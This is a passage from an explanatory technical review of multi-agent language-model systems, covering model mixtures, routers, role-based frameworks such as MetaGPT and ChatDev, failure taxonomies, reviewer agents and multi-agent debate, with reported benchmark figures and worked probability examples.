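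On MATH, the aggregator seems to have contributed to the mixed teams' low scores. Even when all six drafts came from the maths model, the general model's merged answers were right slightly less often than the maths model's own answers. This didn't happen on CRUX, so the mixed teams' low scores there mostly reflect worse drafts.

Voting has the same weakness when members differ in ability. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 commercial and open models. On the harder of two question sets, a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the group's best member.

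Mixing did help when questions from all three of Li and colleagues' tests were pooled without labels showing which test each came from. The coding model had the best average of any single model, 54.7%. When the general model merged six of the coding model's drafts, the average rose to 59.7%. Merging three drafts from the coding model with three from the maths model reached 60.0%. But sending each question to the right specialist, with one call per question and no merging, would have averaged 61.7%.

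### Sending each question to one model

A router is a program that chooses which model should answer a question. In *The Avengers*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built one for ten open models of about 7 billion parameters each. The router turns each question in a calibration set into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorts the questions into 64 clusters, and records each model's score on each cluster. It sends a new question to the model with the best record on the nearest cluster. That model answers ten times, and a vote among those answers decides the final one.

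Over 15 sets of questions, the router averaged 70.5%, slightly more than GPT-4.1, OpenAI's flagship of April 2025, at 69.2%. The ten individual models averaged 50.0%, and the best of them averaged 60.9%. A mixture-of-agents built from all ten scored 56.7%, and one built from the three best models for each task scored 60.2%. The comparison may favour the router, because its score and those of the single models include ten-sample voting, and Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the mixtures' scores do too. They attribute the mixtures' low scores to small models' limited room for long prompts and weaker ability to follow instructions.

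Most of the router's advantage came from recognising the type of question. Using the best model for each set of questions would have scored 69.6%, about a point less than the router. The differences between models were also large and easy to learn. On AIME, a mathematics competition, one model scored 61.7% and the next best scored 15.0%. The router was calibrated on 70% of the questions in every set.

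Routers do much worse when the models are strong generalists. In Chen's pool of 15 models, the best single model answered 92.3% of a mixed set correctly, and a perfect router would have reached 96.7%. Of the four real routers Chen tested, the best closed about 9% of that gap, an improvement within the margin of error. Another, a language model given descriptions of all the candidates, sent every question to the same model. Chen's explanation is that it is hard to tell from a question's wording which strong model will get it right.

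Adding more models doesn't solve this. In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on hard science questions. They tried eight ways of choosing the members and three ways of combining them: a router, a vote, and a judge model that picks an answer. Larger pools nearly always did worse than their best member, though groups from a single model family sometimes gained a little. A model's advertised specialty wasn't a reliable guide either, since versions of Llama 3.1 8B retrained for physics and chemistry did worse than the ordinary version even on those subjects.

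### When every member is weak

Routers and votes can only return an answer that some member gave, so their accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every member gets wrong. Chen measured β for 67 models on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, so β was 5.2% and the limit was 94.8%, while the best single model scored 83.6%.

Pairwise correlations between models' errors are not enough to determine β. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and any two of them err independently. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none, depending on whether the third model is also wrong when the other two are. On MATH-500, the pairwise correlations implied a β of about 2.1%, less than half the measured figure.

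Models are more likely to all fail on the same question when it is open-ended. Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model got wrong, but once the answer options were removed, there were 10 questions out of 79 that no model got right. In a large pool, some model will usually pick the right option by luck, but an agent that has to write a program has no options to pick from.

The limit is severe for a team of weak models. If ten models each complete 2% of a set of tasks, a perfect router could complete at most 20%, and only if no two models succeeded on the same task, but they would probably succeed on many of the same easy ones. An aggregator can exceed this limit by writing an answer that no model proposed, but in such a team the aggregator is weak too. *MARS* (2025) gives a small example of how much the final writer matters. On hard science questions, GPT-3.5 as author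 with reviewers from a stronger model scored at most 39.0%, while teams with the stronger model as author scored at least 41.7%.

Combining weak models of similar ability adds diversity with little loss of quality, because the group has no much stronger member whose work would be diluted. Li and colleagues tested this with two small models that each scored about 66% on MMLU. A mixed team reached 70.7%, between the 69.0% from six drafts by one model and the 71.3% from six drafts by the other. Chen found a clearer benefit with six stronger models of similar accuracy. A diverse group beat repeated samples from the best model by 2.7 points on average, although the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant on MATH-500.

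The largest test of small models showed no such benefit. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 4,928 mixtures drawn from 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. Nearly every mixture had a smaller error than the average for teams made up of copies of one of its members. But a mixture of the five models closest in accuracy was not measurably better than five copies of the best of them.

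### From single replies to many steps

Improvements of this size would do little for a long task. If a model gets 66% of steps right and a mixture gets 71%, the chance of completing ten steps without an error rises from 1.6% to 3.3%. Extra votes made each step of the million-step puzzle far more reliable, but merging more drafts has not had the same effect. When Li and colleagues increased the number of drafts from 6 to 30, the score sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

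In *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to make mixtures more flexible by choosing the members again at each reasoning step. A small network selects the next agents based on the question and the latest responses. It learns to favour confident agents, meaning those that put most of the probability on a few possible next words. This training needs no labelled answers, but it can favour a model that is confidently wrong.

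Wu and colleagues' system, with four open models and access to tools, scored 83.7% on MMLU, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary mixture and 62.5% for the best member. That would be a far larger gain than in the other studies, but the members' scores look too low. Wu and colleagues report 41.3% for Llama 3 70B, while Li and colleagues measured 66.4% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on a corrected version of the same test. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from poor prompting or grading of the single models. Wu and colleagues focus on reasoning questions and leave long agent tasks to future work. Marjanović and colleagues switched tools off.

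## Dividing a job into roles

Voting and mixtures give every model the same question. A team can also divide a job as a company does, so that one agent writes the requirements, another the code and a third the tests. In the best-known of these systems, which date from 2023, a single model fills every role. A role is a passage in the prompt that gives the agent a job title, a goal and some constraints, and sometimes a tool that the other agents lack. It adds no knowledge to the model, but it may still help because each agent has a smaller task and the model has to write down a plan before it writes any code.

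### One request in MetaGPT

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) simulates a software company with five roles and a fixed order of work. Its worked example starts with a one-line request for a Python program that lets the user draw an image.

The product manager, an agent that can search the web, expands the request into a requirements document with goals, user stories, rival products and a list of features. The architect turns this into a technical design that names the libraries and files, defines the classes and functions, and shows the order of calls between them. The project manager makes each file a separate task. The engineer writes the files, and the tester writes unit tests, short programs that each check one small part of the code.

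By the time the engineer starts, the other agents have made most of the decisions. Hong and colleagues argue that the engineer then needs only basic programming skills, so there is reason to hope that roles could help a weak model. But in MetaGPT the same model also has to play the architect. The researchers provided the order of work and the outline of each document, but the model has to do the rest, including deciding how to divide the program into files.

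Each agent fills in a fixed template and posts the result to a shared message pool instead of chatting with the others. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs, so the architect receives the requirements but not the tester's reports. An agent starts only when everything it depends on has arrived. The templates are meant to keep details from getting lost as work passes between agents, and the subscriptions keep irrelevant text out of each prompt.

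In the first versions of MetaGPT, agents reviewed code only by reading it and missed errors. Hong and colleagues therefore let the engineer agent write tests and run them. If a test fails, the engineer compares the error with the requirements, the design and its own earlier attempts, then repairs the code and runs it again. The loop ends when the tests pass or after three retries.

In the documents printed in the paper, the request is for a drawing program, but the requirements and the architect's written design describe a colour meter, a tool that shows the colour values under the mouse pointer. The final screenshot shows a drawing program, so the paper probably mixes documents from two runs. Still, a requirements document can have every heading its template requires and describe the wrong product.

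The printed tests contain a smaller mistake. The engineer had already put the colour picker in its own file, as the design required. In the tester's file, a comment suggests moving the picker to a separate file, and the line that imports it is commented out. As printed, the tests would fail even if the picker worked.

### The same kind of job in ChatDev

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations instead of templates. A request such as "develop a Gomoku game" (a five-in-a-row board game) passes through design, coding and testing. In the coding phase, the agents write the program and then fill in the unfinished parts. In the testing phase, a reviewer reads the code and then a tester runs it. The other roles include a chief executive, a chief technology officer and a programmer.

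Every subtask is a conversation between two agents. One gives instructions and the other responds with design or code. They stop when they agree, when two successive revisions leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds of messages. Only the solution passes to the next phase, which keeps prompts short but means later agents can't see why earlier ones made a decision.

Qian and colleagues noticed that the assistant often wrote incomplete or faulty code when its instructions were vague, so they had the two agents briefly swap roles. The assistant first asks the instructor for a missing detail, such as the exact name of a library and the class to use from it, and writes the code once it has the answer. Each exchange deals with one problem, so a faulty program may need several exchanges.

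### What the roles added

GPT-4 played every role in MetaGPT's main tests. The roles together solved 85.9% of the 164 short Python exercises in HumanEval and 87.7% of the 427 in MBPP, a similar set. But GPT-4 alone was already good at these exercises, and its score depended on how the researchers worded the prompt and extracted the code from the reply.

| System | HumanEval |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, OpenAI's published score | 67% |
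| GPT-4 alone, three set-ups tried by Hong and colleagues | 72%, 80% and 81% |
| MetaGPT without running the code | about 82% |
| MetaGPT | 85.9% |

Letting MetaGPT run its code raised its score by 4.2 points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP. Without running the code, it did about as well on HumanEval as GPT-4 alone in its best set-up. So on these exercises the roles and documents contributed almost nothing, and the gain came from repeatedly testing and fixing the code, which a single agent can also do. In *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) rebuilt more than 20 such systems in one codebase. They judged the effect of MetaGPT's communication structure to be negligible, and could not apply the existing structure to HumanEval or MBPP.

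Roles are more likely to matter for whole programs. Hong and colleagues compared MetaGPT with ChatDev on seven small projects, including a snake game and a viewer for Excel files. They rated each program from 1 (it doesn't work) to 4 (flawless). MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25, although another table in the paper gives 3.9 and 2.1. Letting MetaGPT run its code raised its rating only from 3.67 to 3.75, but cut the number of corrections a person had to make from 2.25 per program to 0.83. The version that didn't run its code averaged 3.36 across the full set of 70 projects, so the seven may have been easier than most.

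In another test, Hong and colleagues removed roles one at a time.

| Roles | Rating (1 to 4) | Human corrections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
| Engineer, product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.20 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

These results come from only two tasks, so they are weaker evidence for roles than they appear. The first row is also odd, because GPT-4 solved about four in five short exercises alone, yet got the lowest possible rating as a lone engineer. The engineer's prompt may have been written for an engineer who is given a design, in which case GPT-4 would have done better alone with an ordinary prompt. The full team also cost about 50% more than the lone engineer, so the comparison was not made at equal budgets.

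Hong and colleagues also gave the roles to weaker models on five of the projects. The programs' average rating was 3.8 with GPT-4, 2.8 with GPT-3.5 and 1.4 with DeepSeek Coder 33B, an open model for programming. If the graders gave whole-number ratings, an average of 1.4 means that at least three of DeepSeek's five programs didn't work at all. The paper has no scores for GPT-3.5 or DeepSeek working alone on these projects, so we can't tell whether the roles helped them. But the procedure that worked well with GPT-4 did not make up for a weaker model.

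The best evidence that roles can help a weaker model comes from ChatDev. GPT-3.5 alone solved between 35% and 58% of HumanEval problems in Hong and colleagues' tests. Qian and colleagues used it for every system they compared on a new collection of software requests. The share of programs that ran was 36% for GPT-Engineer (a single agent that writes a program in one pass), 41% for MetaGPT and 88% for ChatDev.

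Some of ChatDev's gain came from the roles themselves. When Qian and colleagues kept the phases but deleted the role descriptions from the prompts, the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. They looked at the conversations to find out why. A programmer whose role included a preference for graphical interfaces wrote programs that had them, while one without a role wrote command-line programs. A reviewer described as careful about bugs was more likely to find them. A single agent's prompt could include the same instructions.

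A program that runs may still be wrong. Only 56% of ChatDev's programs were free of placeholders, which mark code that the model never wrote. Qian and colleagues did not test whether the programs did what the user wanted. They measured how well each program matched the request by comparing numerical representations of the two, and all three systems scored between 0.76 and 0.80. ChatDev also used about three times as many tokens as GPT-Engineer. Qian and colleagues concede that the agents tend to implement simple logic and that the method suits prototypes better than complex applications.

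The two papers rank the systems in opposite orders, and each puts its own system first. They used different tasks and measures, and the choice of model may also have mattered. MetaGPT relies on the model to fill in long templates, which GPT-4 could do more reliably than GPT-3.5.

Neither experiment shows that roles let a model do a job it was too weak to do alone. MetaGPT used one of the strongest models then available. ChatDev used a weaker one, but a single agent with that model still produced a running program about a third of the time.

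### How often the programs are right

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) checked whether ChatDev's programs were correct. They gave it 32 requests, from a body-mass index calculator to a two-player chess game, with the much stronger GPT-4o in every role. ChatDev got 25.0% of them right, compared with 89.6% on HumanEval. Its chess program compiled and passed its reviews but had bugs because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

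Cemri and colleagues then tried two changes. First they rewrote the role descriptions so that only the senior agent could end a conversation and reviewers had to look for unusual cases. This raised the number of correct programs from 8 to 11 (34.4%). Then they changed the order of work so that the program could go back for revisions until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied every review. This raised the number to 13 (40.6%). The gains are small enough that they could be partly luck.

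They also tested roles on school maths problems, using a framework called AG2, and found that a clearer prompt did at least as well as more specialised roles. In the basic version, one agent posed the problem and a second solved it with the help of Python. GPT-4 scored 84.8% this way and 89.8% with a clearer prompt that asked it to verify its answer. It scored 85.5% when the work was divided between a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, which was not a statistically significant gain over the basic version. With GPT-4o, the three roles and the clearer prompt both scored about 89%.

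### Fourteen ways to fail

Cemri and colleagues collected 1,642 traces (records of complete runs) from seven frameworks to find out what goes wrong. Six experts read 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and drew up MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. On a test sample, its labels agreed with the experts' 94% of the time.

| Group | Share of failures | Most common failures in the group |
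|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), guessing instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

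A single agent can also fail in many of these ways, such as by repeating a step, ignoring a requirement or acting against its own reasoning. The two failures that most clearly depend on having more than one agent, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, together account for less than 3%. The collection has no single-agent runs for comparison, so it can't show how many of the failures came from dividing the work.

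A run can still fail when one agent doesn't share information that another needs. In one trace, a supervisor agent repeatedly failed to log in to a service through another agent that handled the phone. The phone agent had access to the required username format but didn't pass it on, and the supervisor didn't ask for it.

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't fix these problems, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. Their redesign of ChatDev partly supports this, since it improved the results without changing the model. But their figures also show how much the model matters. They ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on 100 programming tasks with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open programming model, and again with the older and much smaller CodeLlama-7B.

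| Failure | ChatDev runs with Qwen (of 100) | ChatDev runs with CodeLlama (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know when to stop | 94 | 97 |
| Acted against its own reasoning | 20 | 93 |
| Drifted off the task | 9 | 76 |
| Restarted the conversation | 2 | 50 |
| Lost earlier parts of the conversation | 1 | 46 |
| Stepped outside its role | 4 | 45 |

Across all 14 kinds of failure, runs averaged 2.9 failures with Qwen and 8.0 with CodeLlama. The failure to stop looks like a fault in ChatDev, because it occurred in nearly every ChatDev run with both models but in only 3 runs in 100 when Qwen played the roles in MetaGPT. Most of the other failures depended on the model. A model that forgets the conversation or leaves its role can't do its part in even a well-designed procedure.

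MetaGPT's documents reduced the damage but didn't remove it. Its runs averaged 2.1 kinds of failure with Qwen and 5.8 with CodeLlama, which ignored the task's requirements in 94 runs out of 100. These counts measure how orderly the work was. They don't measure how often the programs were right, because the study gives no success rates for these runs and a run can succeed despite some failures.

### Why hand-overs are hard for weak models

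A program that connects agents has to extract the message, code or task list from each reply. If a reply doesn't follow the expected format, the next agent may receive nothing, even when the content was right.

Huang and colleagues found many failures of this kind in AgentVerse, a 2023 framework that chooses roles for each question instead of using a fixed set. The model must first name a specified number of experts in a required format. Copies of the model then play these experts and work on the answer over several rounds, with some criticism of each other's work. With Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open model, format errors caused 57.4% of AgentVerse's failures on MATH (competition problems) and 52.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The remaining failures were wrong answers.

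On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, format errors accounted for 22.3% of failures. The published shares for that test add up to 102%, so at least one of them is wrong. The lower share of format errors on this test doesn't necessarily mean the model followed the format better, because it probably got more of these questions wrong.

The problem depended on model size. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, AgentVerse fell far behind the other methods with the two smaller models but not with the two larger ones. The researchers suggest that systems with role assignments and structured messages need models with a minimum level of language ability, below which failures to follow instructions outweigh any benefit from the team. On short exam questions, such a team can therefore need a more capable model than answering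 directly does.

More hand-overs make this worse. A model that follows the required format 99% of the time will get through ten hand-overs without a formatting error about 90% of the time. If it follows the format only 80% of the time, that falls to about 11%. A single agent also has to format its tool commands correctly, but a team has to format its hand-overs as well.

If a program rejects malformed messages and allows up to three independent attempts at each, a model that formats a message correctly 80% of the time gets through all ten hand-overs about 92% of the time. Retrying doesn't help if the model misreads the template the same way every time.

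The program cannot check whether a correctly formatted message is any good. An architect has to foresee what the engineer will need to know, and the engineer has to follow a long design that it didn't write. A single agent can go back to its own earlier reasoning, while an engineer in MetaGPT has only the documents it receives. Since one model plays all the roles, the engineer may also share the architect's misunderstanding and miss the mistake. Weak models are often poor at the careful writing and reading that these hand-overs require.

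Answer format also affects the scores these systems receive. AgentVerse with Llama-3.3-70B scored 79.0% on MATH when a language model judged the answers, but 25.6% when a simple program looked for answers in a fixed format. Huang and colleagues checked the grading by hand and found that the language-model judges were right more than 98% of the time, while the best of the three fixed-format methods was right about 65%. Some published differences between frameworks may therefore come from how they format their answers.

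### Fixed roles by 2026

By 2025, according to Huang and colleagues, researchers were moving from simulated companies with fixed roles to systems that choose the roles, or the whole order of work, to suit the task. In AFlow, for example, a strong model repeatedly redesigns the procedure and tests each version on sample problems. MAS-GPT is a model trained to design a new team of agents for each question.

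These newer designs helped modestly. Across ten tests of maths, science, medicine and coding, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 58.9% alone, 61.2% with AgentVerse and 63.6% with MAS-GPT. Qwen-2.5-72B averaged 62.1% alone, 61.2% with AgentVerse and 63.4% with MAS-GPT. Both models were already competent at most of these tests, and the questions required a single answer rather than a long series of actions.

Huang and colleagues also used GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks require agents to find information with tools such as a web browser. With GPT-4.1, a role-playing framework called OWL completed 33.9% of the tasks. A simpler design, a loop of reasoning and tool use, completed 46.1% using less than half as many tokens. With the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, both completed 26.7%. The comparison may be unfair to OWL, because they had limited its retries and web use to save money.

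Single models have since caught up with the teams of 2023. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, solves 85.4% of HumanEval on its own, nearly the same as MetaGPT's score. Time horizons have grown from minutes for GPT-4 to many hours in 2026, so a single model can now write a small game without a simulated company. Any agent with a command line can also run and repair code in a loop, which was the most useful part of MetaGPT.

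## Agents that check each other's work

Running a program exposes some of its mistakes. A second agent that reads the program may catch others, and it can also check plans and arguments, which can't be run. Published systems use three designs. In the first, a reviewer accepts or rejects each draft. In the second, a critic lists faults and the author revises the draft. In the third, called debate, every agent answers the question, reads the other agents' answers and revises its own, usually over two or three rounds.

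Checking could matter most for models that are wrong more often than right. When a question has two possible answers, a vote among such models makes the result worse. But a reviewer that is more likely to accept a right draft than a wrong one raises the share of remaining drafts that are right.

### How much reviewers can add

Suppose a model's drafts are correct 30% of the time, and a reviewer accepts 80% of correct drafts and 50% of wrong ones. From 100 drafts, the reviewer accepts 24 of the 30 correct ones and 35 of the 70 wrong ones, so 41% of the accepted drafts are correct. If three such reviewers must all accept a draft and their mistakes are independent, about 15 correct drafts and 9 wrong ones get through, so 64% of the accepted drafts are correct. The team then writes about four drafts for each one it accepts.

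In general, let p be the share of drafts that are right, a the share of right drafts that a reviewer accepts, and b the share of wrong drafts it accepts. With m independent reviewers,

odds that an accepted draft is right = p/(1 − p) × (a/b)ᵐ

Each reviewer in the example multiplies the odds that an accepted draft is right by 1.6. Once accepted drafts are right more than half the time, voting can make the team's answer more reliable. If the team collects accepted drafts until one answer leads by five, that answer is right 94% of the time, even if all the wrong drafts agree. This takes about 67 drafts and 130 reviews. With a lead of 12, the team would complete 100 such steps in a row about 89% of the time, using about 54,000 model calls. Without reviewers, a team that relied on voting would almost never complete ten steps in a row.

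The number of reviewers and drafts needed rises quickly as the models get weaker. If only 2% of drafts are right, the team needs nine such reviewers for more than half of the accepted drafts to be right, and it writes more than 200 drafts for each one it accepts.

Extra reviewers don't help if they all make the same errors. If three reviewers give the same verdict on every draft, accuracy stays at 41%, the same as with one reviewer. Extra reviewers can even lower accuracy. If all three pass the same wrong drafts but reject right ones independently, 15 right drafts and 35 wrong ones get through, and accuracy falls back to about 30%. Copies of one model are likely to have this problem because they tend to make the same errors.

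One bad step can ruin a long task, as it can when agents vote without reviewers. The answer that passes review most often wins the vote, and it may be persuasive but wrong.

### Whether weak models can judge work they cannot do

Some work is much easier to check than to do. Finding the factors of 3,233 takes some effort, but confirming that 53 × 61 = 3,233 takes one multiplication. If most tasks were like this, a weak model could check work it could rarely produce.

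In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters could judge solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. Each model judged solutions written by all 15, without seeing the right answer. Overall, models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging solutions.

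The models often checked a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. On hard problems, their own answers were wrong more often, which led them to reject correct solutions. Of the reviews that rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, 39.1% contained a mistake of this kind.

On mathematics problems that the 15 models solved only 10% to 30% of the time, even the better reviewers levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 65%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right drafts accepted and the share of wrong drafts rejected, so a coin toss scores 50%. The reviewer in the example above also scores 65%, so it is roughly typical of a good reviewer on hard mathematics. On hard problems in the other two subjects, a reviewer's ability made almost no difference, and on hard text reasoning the reviewers did worse than chance.

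Reviewers with the same balanced accuracy of 65% can differ in how much they help. If 30% of drafts are right and a reviewer accepts 50% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, 52% of the drafts it accepts are right, instead of 41%. Strict reviewers therefore suit a team that can produce many drafts.

One advantage of weak models is that their mistakes are easier to spot. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. On a set of fairly easy problems, review by GPT-4o narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

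But GPT-4o was a strong reviewer. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could replace it with little loss only when the problems were very easy or very hard, or when the model being reviewed was strong, and in those cases neither reviewer helped much.

Another way to measure the gap between judging and producing is to let a model filter its own answers. *Mind the Gap* (2024) did this for Qwen-1.5 models of seven sizes on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows the results when each model reasoned about an answer before judging it right or wrong. The last column divides the gain from filtering by the largest possible gain.

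| Parameters | Accuracy without filtering | Gain from filtering (points) | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | 0% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.6 | 2% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.4 | 5% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 4.1 | 9% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.8 | 5% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 3.1 | 10% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 3.6 | 14% |

The smallest and weakest model gained nothing. Larger models tended to remove a larger share of their remaining errors, though the trend was uneven. With three other ways of judging, the study found no clear relation between the gap and training compute, and filtering made some models less accurate. All these gains are much smaller than those in the reviewer example, partly because each model judged its own work.

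Stronger models give a more hopeful but limited result. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three of them judged each step of their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. This shows only that they did better than a model that approved every step, for which the two shares would be equal.

Facts are harder to check by reasoning, because a model that never learned a date cannot work it out. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that, for models trained on invented facts, judging a fact was easier than recalling it only within a certain range of exposure to the data.

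### Critics who ask for changes

Unlike a reviewer, a critic can help the author produce a correct answer when every draft was wrong, but it can also lead the author to abandon a correct one.

Suppose each round of revision corrects a share r of a team's wrong answers and makes a share v of its right ones wrong. If the team's accuracy was q, it becomes q(1 − v) + (1 − q)r, which is an improvement only if q is below r/(r + v). If the two rates stay the same, repeated rounds move every team towards an accuracy of r/(r + v), whether it started above or below.

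A poor critic can help a weak author and harm a strong one. If the critic corrects 10% of wrong answers (r) and spoils 20% of right ones (v), repeated rounds move accuracy toward 33%. After one round, an author who is right 20% of the time improves to 24%, while one who is right 60% of the time drops to 52%. To make a weak team competent, the critic has to correct wrong answers at a much higher rate than it spoils right ones.

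### The first debates

In debate, every agent both writes an answer and critiques the others' answers. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual form in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of a model first answer the question separately. A program then shows each copy the others' answers and asks for an updated response, and can repeat this for more rounds.

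In one worked example, two agents had to count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answered 225 and the other 595, which is correct. After reading both solutions, the first agent corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 in the next round.

The main tests used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds, including the first answers.

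| Method | Arithmetic | School maths (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0% | 77.0% | 63.9% |
| One agent that criticises its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% | 57.7% |
| Majority vote | 69.0% | 81.0% | not reported |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% | 71.1% |

Debate scored highest on every test, and some groups reached the right answer even though every member had started with a wrong one, which is impossible with voting. But most of the margins of error were around four points, so debate's lead over voting on school maths may be due to chance. Debate also used two replies per agent, while voting needs only one. ChatGPT already solved most of these problems alone, so the experiment did not test weak models.

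*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with methods that use less compute on seven sets of questions, using GPT-3.5. Debate did not reliably beat repeated sampling with a majority vote. At its best settings, Du and colleagues' debate method beat the vote on medical licensing questions (64% to 60%) but did worse on the clinical part of MMLU (73% to 78%).

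The results of debate depended heavily on its settings. When Smit and colleagues chose the settings on some question sets and tested them on others, a single agent beat most of the debate methods on the non-medical questions. In one design, a "devil" agent always disagreed with an "angel" agent, and a judge decided between them. On average, the design's final answers were worse than the angel's first answers, because the devil also objected to correct ones. Adjusting how readily the agents agreed made debate much better, in some cases better than every method without debate.

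Later tests have also given mixed results. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that debate in the style of Du and colleagues usually beat a single agent, but designs that force agents to disagree sometimes did worse than a single agent when the model was as weak as Llama-3.1-8B. Those comparisons were with one answer from one agent rather than with a vote. According to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), Choi and others found no significant difference in accuracy between debating and answering independently when both used the same rule for combining answers.

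### Debate compared with revising alone

An agent in a debate sees other agents' opinions and also gets another chance to answer the question. To separate the effects of these, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran ten copies of a small model for three rounds, once as a debate in which each copy read the reasoning of the other nine, and once with each copy seeing only its own previous answer. A vote decided the final answer in both cases.

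| Model and test | One agent, one answer | Ten agents revising alone | Ten agents debating | Right answers abandoned in debate | Wrong answers corrected in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 61.0% | 58.8% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 48.3% | 20.7% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 41.0% | 39.3% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 66.7% | 60.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
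| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 65.3% | 62.0% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 47.7% | 45.0% | 21.4% | 15.8% |

Debate scored lower than revising alone in all six cases, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In a third condition, the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen scored higher on GSM-Hard with this irrelevant text (63.2%) than with its peers' work on the actual question.

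Peer pressure may not be the main reason Ministral abandoned 70% of its right answers on GSM-Hard. Bertalanič and Fortuna limited replies on that benchmark to 350 tokens, and their token counts imply that Ministral's debate replies averaged about 338. The limit probably cut off many replies before the final answer. On MMLU-Hard, where replies could be about three times as long, Ministral abandoned only 14.8% of its right answers.

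These weak models roughly doubled their scores on GSM-Hard by revising their answers alone and then voting. The extra computation helped, but communication between the agents did not.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found a small benefit from debate in tests of three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters. In each test, three copies of the same model gave their first answers and then debated for three rounds. Debate was more accurate than a vote on the first answers by 1.2 points for two of the models and by a statistically uncertain 0.5 points for the third, but it used four times as many replies.

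Debate also made the copies fail together more often. The share of questions on which all three agreed on a wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher than when they revised alone. After twelve rounds on questions where they had initially disagreed, three debating copies were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, so a vote taken after debate counted little more than one opinion. Three copies that revised alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10 independent voters.

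### How right answers disappear

When three copies of a model first split two to one and later all agreed, they settled on the majority's first answer 73% to 83% of the time. Batra and colleagues also interrupted agents that were about to change their answers, making them answer right after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. In about half to two-thirds of cases, the agent already gave the answer it would later argue for, compared with 13% to 35% when agents revised alone.

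Much of the written reasoning therefore seems to justify a decision that the model has already made. This doesn't prove blind conformity, because an agent can decide as soon as it reads a good argument, and the other agents' reasoning did have more influence than their bare answers. The same message also had more influence if the program described its author as having a strong track record on similar questions. Such a description might help a real team if it were true.

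An agent that gives in to the majority can still retain the information behind its first answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tested models on questions that require an intermediate fact, and found that after they adopted the majority's answer, their internal activity still represented the fact that had led to their original one. Agents also gave in far more often when the prompt did not show them their own earlier answers, with the share rising from 8% to 89% for Qwen3.5-4B.

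Agents also change their answers when someone merely asks them to think again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) therefore measures these changes separately from those that follow other agents' opinions. The abandonment rates in the table above include both kinds.

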